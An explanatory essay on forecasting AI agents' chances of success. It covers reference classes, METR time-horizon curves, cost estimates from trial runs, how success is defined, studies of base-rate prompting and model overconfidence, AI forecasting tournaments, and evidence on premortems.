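Suppose an agent is about to change how an online shop's database stores addresses. It has completed 35% of its past software repairs, 60% of its two-hour tasks and none of its four database changes. All three figures are true base rates for the new task, but they give very different forecasts. The logician John Venn described this problem in 1876 using the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The man's chance of living to sixty-one depended on whether one counted him among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or people with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later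 called this the problem of the reference class.

A feature of the new task is worth matching in past cases only if success rates differ with it. For a coding agent, the programming language may matter, but the day of the week probably doesn't. Matching on every feature would leave no past cases to compare with, because only the new task itself matches in every respect.

### Blending a broad class with a narrow one

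A forecaster can use both a broad class and a narrow one by treating the broad class as a number of extra cases. If the broad class has a success rate of *m* and a weight of *w* cases, and the narrow class has *k* successes in *n* cases, then:

forecast = (*w* × *m* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*)

For the database change, the broad class is all software repairs, which have a success rate of 35%. Giving this class a weight of 20 means counting it as 7 successes in 20 cases. Adding the 4 past database changes, none of which succeeded, gives an estimated success rate of 7/24, or 29%.

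Four failures lower the forecast by only six points. That isn't unreasonable, because an agent with a 35% chance of success on each attempt would fail four times in a row about 18% of the time (0.65⁴).

The weight of 20 depends on how much success rates vary from one kind of repair to another, not on how many repairs are on record. A thousand past repairs would make the 35% more precise but wouldn't justify a larger weight. In the usual statistical model, where these rates follow a beta distribution with standard deviation *s*, the right weight is *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1. A weight of 20 corresponds to an *s* of about 10 percentage points, so most kinds of repair would succeed between 25% and 45% of the time.

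| Standard deviation of success rates between kinds of repair | Weight of the broad class | Forecast after 0 successes in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90 | 34% |
| about 10 points | 20 | 29% |
| 20 points | 4.7 | 19% |
| 30 points | 1.5 | 10% |

If the weight is too large, every kind of repair gets nearly the same forecast, which may be right on average but is little use for ranking. If it is too small, luck in a few runs determines the ranking. Past runs can help choose the weight, but luck affects them too. With only four cases of each kind, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points even if every kind had the same true rate of 35%.

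When the narrow class consists of earlier attempts at the same task, the broad class deserves hardly any weight. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rate on the mixed third was about 50%, the formula gives the broad class a weight of 0.5. One earlier failure would then lower the forecast from 50% to 17%, and one earlier success would raise it to 83%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task will often succeed all six times.

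### Success as a function of length

Instead of sorting tasks into kinds, a forecaster can use a curve that gives a success rate for every length of task. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by how long the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR's curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. The curve is logistic:

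*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *S* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler formula. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, success falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

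*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of 4 hours completes 84% of 1-hour tasks and 25% of 8-hour tasks. Ord suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, an 8-hour task is like eight 1-hour tasks in a row, and the chance of completing all eight is 0.84⁸, or about 25%.

| Length of task | Half-life model, *h* = 4 hours | Logistic curve, *h* = 4 hours, *β* = 0.8 |
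|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 19% |

The logistic curve fits METR's results better than the half-life model does. Under the half-life model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which imply a *β* of about 0.8. The half-life model would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. As a check on an agent's plans, it would therefore overestimate the chance of success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones.

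Ord has since abandoned the constant half-life and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk were constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent then completes 73% of 1-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that figure would predict 28% for 4-hour tasks, but the real rate would be 45%, because the agent still completes most of the easy ones.

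A forecast for a whole task can use the curve's success rate whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters when someone breaks a long plan into short stages and looks up a success rate for each. On the logistic curve above, eight separate 1-hour tasks would all succeed only 10% of the time if their outcomes were independent, compared with 36% for one 8-hour task. Multiplying the stages' success rates can therefore be far too pessimistic.

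The opposite error is also possible. Zhao ran four experiments in which two open models solved problems with checkable steps. The models did worse on the same first steps when the problem had twice as many steps in total. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the longer problems. An agent may therefore be less reliable in the first hour of a long task than on a one-hour task.

Length also predicts difficulty less well for some tasks than for others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for the models hardly changed as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Knowing that one task takes 5 minutes and another 25 is therefore little help in predicting which one an agent is more likely to complete.

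The planning fallacy can also return when someone estimates a task's length. METR had professionals do most of its tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, but nobody has timed a new task, so someone has to guess its length. A planner who thinks a 4-hour task will take 2 hours will read a 64% chance of success off the logistic curve instead of 50%.

### How quickly old rates go out of date

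A record of earlier models' runs soon becomes too pessimistic a guide to newer models. METR found in a 2025 paper that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months. At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 3.4 in a year. If the leading model succeeds on 50% of 4-hour tasks now, the leading model a year later would succeed on about 73% (with *β* at 0.8). An agent that correctly forecast 73% would then look overconfident compared with the previous year's record.

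Progress has sometimes been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a January prediction that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about 5 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

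For a 5-hour task, the change from one model to the next would raise the expected success rate from 50% to 67%. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to success rates between 51% and 89%. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. The suite it introduced in January 2026 contains only 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

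The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit of the test. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

Old runs can still help a forecaster judge which tasks are harder. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that uses the same slope for all models. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Their own methods, which also share a curve relating human time to difficulty, improved on that. A forecaster could therefore take the shape of the curve from many older runs and use a few new ones to estimate the current model's level. That estimate is only as good as the new sample, but it needs far fewer runs than rebuilding the whole curve.

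### The same model on different work

A recent record can still mislead if it comes from a different kind of work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 38 hours on a set of machine-learning problems, three times METR's estimate for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how the two projects measured task length, because a language model estimated how many hours the WeirdML problems would take a human.

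The contrast with everyday work inside AI companies is much larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), these agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such internal figures with METR-style horizons that Naam inferred from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's.

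If *β* is 0.8 in both settings, a 33-fold difference would lower an 80% forecast to about 20%. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, but they may be accurate about a different class of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests may be impossible.

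METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to all work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, including self-driving and computer use, where horizons grew similarly but differed in length. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even when the work is similar, the human times have to be measured the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that METR's horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if its human times were off by as much as people typically differ, though the doubling time would barely change. If an agent has a 4-hour horizon, a shift of that size would move its forecast chance of success on a 4-hour task from 50% to either 34% or 66%. A company could easily make such an error by timing its own experienced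 staff and looking up the result on METR's curve, because METR's contractors were new to each project and probably took longer.

### Running the task once

When no past cases are close enough, a forecaster can sometimes run the task once and use that as evidence. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested this as a way to forecast cost, using an agent built on Kimi K3 and five software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each repair had 12 descriptions, ranging from raw test output to a full specification, including one that gave away the solution. The agent attempted every repair 15 times with each description at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in total.

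Smékal then forecast the cost of each repair using the other four. Those four were used only for relative costs, such as how much more a run costs at high effort than at low effort. Smékal estimated the new repair's general cost level from one or more trial runs with the full specification at the lowest effort. The forecasts covered 160 combinations of repair, description and effort, excluding the description that gave away the solution.

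| Trial runs | Cost of trials | Median error | Forecasts within 50% of the actual cost | Multiplier that covers 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% | not reported |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% | 1.7 |

The multiplier works like an uplift on a public project. It raises a $1 forecast from one trial to a budget of $1.90, which would be enough in 90% of settings.

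One trial also improved the ranking, raising the correlation between forecast and actual cost at a given level of effort from 0.08 to 0.72. Bai's agents, which forecast their own token use without running the task, reached a correlation of 0.39 at best.

The 161% error may make reference classes look less accurate than they are. As Smékal writes the formula, the forecast without a trial ignores how much the other four repairs cost overall and starts every new repair at the same default level. But using their average cost would probably not have helped much, because the repairs' median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. Forecasting each repair's median from the geometric mean of the other four would typically miss by a factor of 2.5. It would also put the cheapest and most expensive repairs in the wrong order, with forecasts of $0.51 and $0.29 respectively.

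The 2,700 runs show in detail how much cost varies when Kimi K3 repeats the same repair, but they show much less about how repairs differ from each other, because they cover only five repairs, all from one benchmark. A class of several hundred repairs, sorted by size or by the number of files involved, might predict a new one far better than four did here. The single trial might also do worse on repairs whose costs follow a different pattern.

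A trial run is also less useful than its low price suggests. Across all settings, the agent solved four of the five repairs at least 98% of the time, so the trial had usually finished the job already. The forecast was then useful only to someone who wanted to run the job again. A trial would make sense for a task that recurs every night, or for comparing the cost of different settings, but not for deciding whether to start a single expensive project.

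A record of costs has to include the settings as well as the task. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the repair. Replacing the full specification with a short description of the problem raised the cost by 30% on average, but by 115% on one repair.

### What to record as success

A base rate also depends on what counts as success. In August 2025, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did the work needed 1.3 hours per task on average. METR graded the agent's code with the tests those people wrote, which the agent couldn't see, and it passed 38% of the time.

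METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None could have been merged into the project without further work. Of the four that passed, all had too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still didn't implement the task correctly.

Judged against this record, an agent's forecast of a 38% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated if success means passing the tests, but greatly overconfident if it means writing code that the project can use.

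Four passing submissions are too few to show how often passing code is usable. If half of all passing submissions were ready to merge, METR would still have found none among four about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and newer models may write better documentation and tests. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers still rejected half of the submissions that had passed the tests on SWE-bench. If maintainers rejected the same share in a class with a 60% pass rate, the base rate for usable code would be 30%.

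In METR's review, submissions that passed the tests had problems with documentation, formatting and test coverage about as often as submissions that failed them. A record of test results would therefore be little help in predicting which working code a maintainer would reject for those reasons.

Recording how much work remains after an agent's attempt may be more useful than recording whether the agent succeeded. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Someone deciding whether to delegate a task could count that as a saving, even though every submission fails by the stricter standard. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers who made them were not the projects' own developers.

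Records of real work also have to include how much help the agent had. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Counting these as successes would make the base rate too high for an agent working alone.

OpenAI's charts also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can distort a base rate in either direction. If 46 tasks succeeded, 54 failed, and 20 had unclear outcomes, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 55%.

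Runs that hit a limit need a separate label too. Smékal first limited each run to 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs, more often when the agent had a sparse description. When Smékal repeated those runs with a 120-turn limit, 108 finished. Recording the original 112 as failures would have made agents with sparse descriptions look less likely to succeed, when they mainly took longer.

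## Do base rates or a track record correct a model's forecasts?

Reminding a model to think about base rates has barely improved its forecasts. Showing a model its own successes and failures has worked better. It made some models noticeably less overconfident, though all of them remained somewhat overconfident.

The reminder requires the model to recall the base rate, while the list of results requires it to calculate the rate. Someone could also tell the model the rate, but there is much less evidence on how that affects its forecasts.

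### Reminders to use base rates

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a plain request for a probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, months after their training data ended. The questions included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether a French weather station would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8.

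The table shows how five of the variations changed the Brier score compared with the plain request. A negative number means better forecasts, and an asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

| What the model had to do | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* | 15.2 points |
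| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* | 15.9 points |
| Estimate rates for several reference classes and weight them by relevance | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 points |
| Start from a prior probability and update it for each piece of information (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030* | +0.025* | 19.9 points |
| Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033* | +0.028* | 17.5 points |

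The first two instructions helped only in the simpler analysis, which treats about 390 forecasts as independent. The forecasts weren't independent, because all four models were given the same 100 questions, so a question that happened to suit a prompt could count in its favor four times. In the main analysis, which accounted for this, no prompt did significantly better than the plain request.

The small gains, if real, are large relative to the models' advantage over answering 50% every time. That baseline has a Brier score of 0.25, and the four models' averages ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so an improvement of 0.014 would be a large part of the difference. But the first two instructions also lowered the average forecast from 45% to 43%, so the models may just have given lower probabilities across the board, without ranking the questions any better.

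Using several reference classes did no better than using one. The Bayesian prompt's poor result is more surprising, because Bayesian reasoning is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence about the case at hand. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. A model doing this might count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose it starts at even odds and reads three news reports, each of which seems to double the odds. It ends at 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three reports repeat one press release, the odds should have doubled only once, giving a forecast of 67%. The Bayesian prompt produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, which fits this explanation. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning also produced forecasts far from 50% (by 17.2 points) without making them less accurate.

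A second study combined the more promising instructions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Telling models to start from the historical frequency and reason step by step changed the Brier score by 0.000 in the main analysis. No combination was significantly better than the plain request, and a prompt written by expert human forecasters was significantly worse.

The students who recalled past assignments before forecasting their next one hardly changed their forecasts either. The models were also at a disadvantage because they had to recall the historical frequencies from memory and could have gotten them wrong. The base rate didn't help with some questions, such as whether one December day would be warmer than another, because the answer is yes about half the time.

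### Do newer models benefit?

All six of these models are now old, and later evidence about base-rate prompts is indirect. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), surveyed the people who built bots for its spring 2026 tournament. Bots that rigorously estimated base rates scored no better than the others (a correlation of 0.02 across 41 bots). With so few bots, the true correlation could be from about −0.3 to 0.3. Builders also chose their own methods, and a strong model may consider base rates without being told to.

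*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. It instructed every model to "Set the outside view first" and move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justified. It also gave them a formula for events that happen at a steady rate. If an event occurred *k* times in *n* years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*kt*/*n*). For an event that happened three times in ten years, the chance in the next six months is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%.

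Ye and colleagues gave this advice in all three of their test conditions, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but the advice wasn't enough by itself. Without access to news, the models' Brier scores averaged about 0.76, compared with 0.77 for giving every outcome the same probability. These scores add up the errors for every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with Schoenegger's. Access to dated news articles improved the scores of all 12 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 0.65 to 0.55. However, the questions were a hard test for base rates because Ye and colleagues had removed events for which market prices already implied a nearly certain outcome.

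In one condition, the models also kept a notebook of their earlier forecasts and evidence on the same event. This improved the Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. The notebook contained no outcomes, so the models could not use it to check how often they had been right.

### Showing a model its own results

Barkan and colleagues did give models such a record in the second of their three experiments. Each model played a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row, each to solve one short Python problem. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. After each accepted job, the model learned whether its code had worked, and it could still see the full history of the experiment.

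Every model in the original group had solved the same half of the problems and failed the other half. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced problems that did not fit this pattern. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would therefore break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per offer.

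The instructions told the model to pay particular attention to jobs it had accepted and failed, because these showed that it had been overconfident.

Even so, every model was still overconfident at the ninth offer. GPT-4.1's average forecast hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less confident and much more selective, accepting only about half of the offers from the fifth onward. Profits rose substantially for GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

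Some remaining overconfidence was reasonable, because eight results are a small sample. Suppose a model initially forecasts that it will solve 80% of the problems, and gives that forecast the weight of ten past cases. If it then solves four of eight, the formula for blending a broad class with a narrow one gives (10 × 0.8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%. A forecast above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to adjust for its record.

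A forecast that barely moves is harder to justify, because a model that goes from 80% to only 79% after those eight results would have to give its initial expectation the weight of more than 200 cases. GPT-4.1 roughly broke even, so about half of the jobs it accepted must have failed, yet it remained about as confident as before. This result comes closer than the other experiments to showing that a model neglects a relevant record. Such neglect is the part of the planning fallacy that overconfidence alone can't establish.

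### How a little less confidence led to far fewer attempts

The share of offers that models accepted fell much more than their stated confidence did, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. They found that each model behaved as if it had a threshold, accepting nearly all offers with a forecast above it and declining nearly all those below it.

A contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success. A risk-averse contractor sets a higher threshold. If *u*(*w*) is the value a model places on having *w* dollars, it is indifferent to an offer when its chance of success *p* satisfies:

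*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

If losing a dollar is three times as bad as gaining one is good, the threshold is 75%, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

Suppose a model with this threshold forecasts chances of success of 90%, 85%, 80%, 80% and 70% for five jobs and accepts the first four. If it lowers every forecast by eight points because of its past failures, it accepts only the first two. Its average confidence falls only from 81% to 73%, but it accepts half as many jobs.

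The five forecasts are still in the same order. Similarly, the models in the experiment that earned much more ranked the problems only slightly better than before. They could already partly tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but this helped little while nearly every forecast was above the threshold. A model that accepts 75% of the solvable jobs and 25% of the unsolvable ones earns an average of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = $0.25 per offer, while a model with the same ranking ability that accepts every job averages $0.

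The models may not have been as risk-averse as these calculations suggest. They were instructed to decline any job they weren't confident of completing, which alone would push the threshold above 50%. A model might also act as if its stated 75% were closer to an even chance, in which case a high threshold would partly correct for inflated forecasts. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions.

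The setup also made the problems easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary work, because each problem could be solved by either all the models or none of them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, as in their first experiment, and models that can reason about their record might learn more from it.

### Telling a model the rate

Barkan and colleagues did not tell the models that half of the problems were solvable. Even if a model had been given this base rate and had answered 50% every time, its forecasts would not have helped it choose between jobs.

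Correcting only the average forecast doesn't require giving the model the rate, because someone can rescale its forecasts afterwards, as Kaddour and colleagues did. Giving the model the rate would be worthwhile if this improved the forecasts in ways that rescaling can't, such as by lowering them more for riskier tasks. To test this, an experiment would have to compare the model's revised forecasts with the rescaled ones, using AUROC as well as the average. Neither Barkan's experiment nor Forecast-Dojo made this comparison.

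In the Metaculus survey, bots that looked up similar questions or prediction markets tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), which hints that outside numbers help. But the survey tested 33 features, and none correlated significantly with the score after correcting for multiple comparisons. A market price also contains far more information than a base rate, because traders have already considered the details of the case.

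### Forecasting world events

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as skilled people do. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be several points better despite the tie. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

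Other comparisons gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that result on the benchmark that had supplied Schoenegger's questions. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) On August 20, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

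Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It argues that the AI systems anchor on market prices, so their forecasts move with the market even when it overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for agents' plans because there is usually no market to consult on whether an agent will fix a particular bug, as there is for an interest-rate decision.

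### Leaked answers

Tournaments about future events have the advantage that nobody knows the answers yet. Tests on past events are faster and cheaper, but a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in an article with the wrong date.

A few leaked answers can improve a model's score more than a better method does. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.215 on questions whose answers haven't leaked, and these make up 90% of the test. If it forecasts the other 10% perfectly, its overall score is 0.9 × 0.215 = 0.194. That improvement of 0.021 is larger than the gain from any of Schoenegger's prompts.

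To keep the models from seeing outcomes, Ye and colleagues tested them only on events that began after each model's knowledge cutoff or release date, and let them search only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast. Because a website can update a page without changing its date, they also had a model check the articles for leaked outcomes. Forecasts stopped at least two days before each market closed.

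Even a model that doesn't know any outcomes can benefit from recent training data. FutureSearch, a company that runs its own test on past events, points out that Claude Opus 5 knew the news of spring 2026 better than models with earlier cutoffs, which could have helped it search more effectively. Recent knowledge could also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best Brier score in Forecast-Dojo. Its knowledge ended two weeks before the test period, while GPT-5.4's ended six months before it.

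Leaks can also distort an agent's own track record. If the solutions to past coding tasks were in its training data, its success rate on those tasks will be too high to use as a base rate for new work.

### From public events to an agent's own work

A model can forecast world events well and still misjudge itself. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in Forecast-Dojo, but King and colleagues found that it couldn't rank business workflows by likelihood of success at all.

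One reason is that public questions come with much more evidence. For example, Metaculus asked in its spring 2026 tournament how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A forecaster can look up past deliveries, analysts' estimates and recent news. In Forecast-Dojo, forecasts improved most between dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared (by 0.071 on the Brier score) and hardly at all when there was little (0.007). Ye and colleagues also kept only events with enough evidence in their archive for an informed forecast. Nobody selects an agent's tasks this way, and the agent can't look up news coverage of a bug it hasn't fixed yet.

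To forecast its own success, a model also needs information about its own abilities. Its training data may describe how earlier models performed, but that record is out of date by the time the new model is in use. This problem doesn't arise when a model forecasts Tesla's deliveries, because the past figures are as useful to a new model as to an old one.

Good forecasts of world events can also be expensive. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol without a notebook averaged 137 searches and other research calls per forecast, at a cost of $4.45. The software repairs in Smékal's experiment typically cost about a dollar or less, so attempting a task of that size would be cheaper than researching its chance of success so thoroughly.

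## Does a premortem improve the judgment of a plan?

Imagining that a plan has failed makes people less confident in it, but researchers have rarely checked whether it makes their forecasts more accurate. Agents complete more tasks when they check their plans against a list of past errors, or when they get warnings from a model trained on failed runs. The clearest test of agents' forecasts used finished code instead of plans. Telling the three models reviewing the code to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but one became more pessimistic about good and bad code alike.

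### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. A team hears the plan for a project it is about to start, and the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. A US weather service handout on the method, *pre mortem*, advises teams to deal with the two or three greatest concerns immediately and reread the list every three to four months.

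*The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the evidence, retells two of Klein's examples. In a military project, a previously silent team member pointed out that the team's algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it. Another team realized that it had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned during a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

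In both cases, someone probably already had the important information, as Seymour Fox did about textbook teams. But Kahneman asked Fox how other teams had fared, while people doing a premortem consider how their own plan could fail, so they stay with the inside view. They could list 30 plausible reasons for failure without learning whether such projects fail 10% or 60% of the time.

### Effects on confidence

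The best-known figure about premortems rests on an inaccurate description of an experiment. Klein wrote that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. According to *The premortem*, the participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who adds three far-fetched reasons for failure to a list of ten has produced 30% more reasons without identifying any more real dangers. In EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), contractors for the US Department of Energy repeat the claim that the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

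Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The experiment measured only confidence, and nobody carried out the plan, so it can't show whether the students were too confident before or after the premortem.

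Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, report two similar experiments at Michigan Technological University. In the first, 53 students rated their confidence in a plan for dealing with a possible security breach at their university. Each student then imagined that the plan had failed (a premortem), imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed significantly from that of the unrelated-task group. In the second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with group discussion, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that people can do the exercise alone, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

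The evidence is less clear on whether people have to imagine that failure is certain. In one Michigan Tech experiment, 72 people gave about as many reasons after a premortem as after imagining a worst case. In another, with 82 people and a less familiar plan, people gave more reasons after the premortem.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest set of studies, found an unwelcome side effect. Its 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, some imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or skipped the exercise. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

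The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, although bad luck is often the right explanation for a wrong basketball prediction. People were also no more likely to take action. Blaming outside causes could help explain this, since someone who expects the weather to ruin a plan has little reason to change it.

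These participants were working on their own goals, and a team whose manager has to revise the plan might respond differently. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that did a premortem early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main worries was that their games were too complex (for example, had too many levels), but few teams scaled back their designs.

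Lowering people's confidence improves their judgment only if they were overconfident, and even then the reduction may be too small. Thesis students in Buehler's study predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible, and just under half finished by that date.

### Finding the right risks

*How to Catch a Black Swan*, by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), comes closest to testing accuracy. They trained teams of four to six experienced program managers and engineers in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible.

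The plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the surprises that occurred. The premortem teams did better at this too. But the study had only 101 participants, or about 20 teams, and they all examined the same project. Counting the real surprises a team named also doesn't penalize false alarms, and a team that lists 60 dangers is more likely to include the right ones than a team that lists 20. To test whether a premortem helps teams tell weak plans from sound ones, researchers would have to give them several plans, only some of which had failed, and see whether they found more serious problems in the failed ones.

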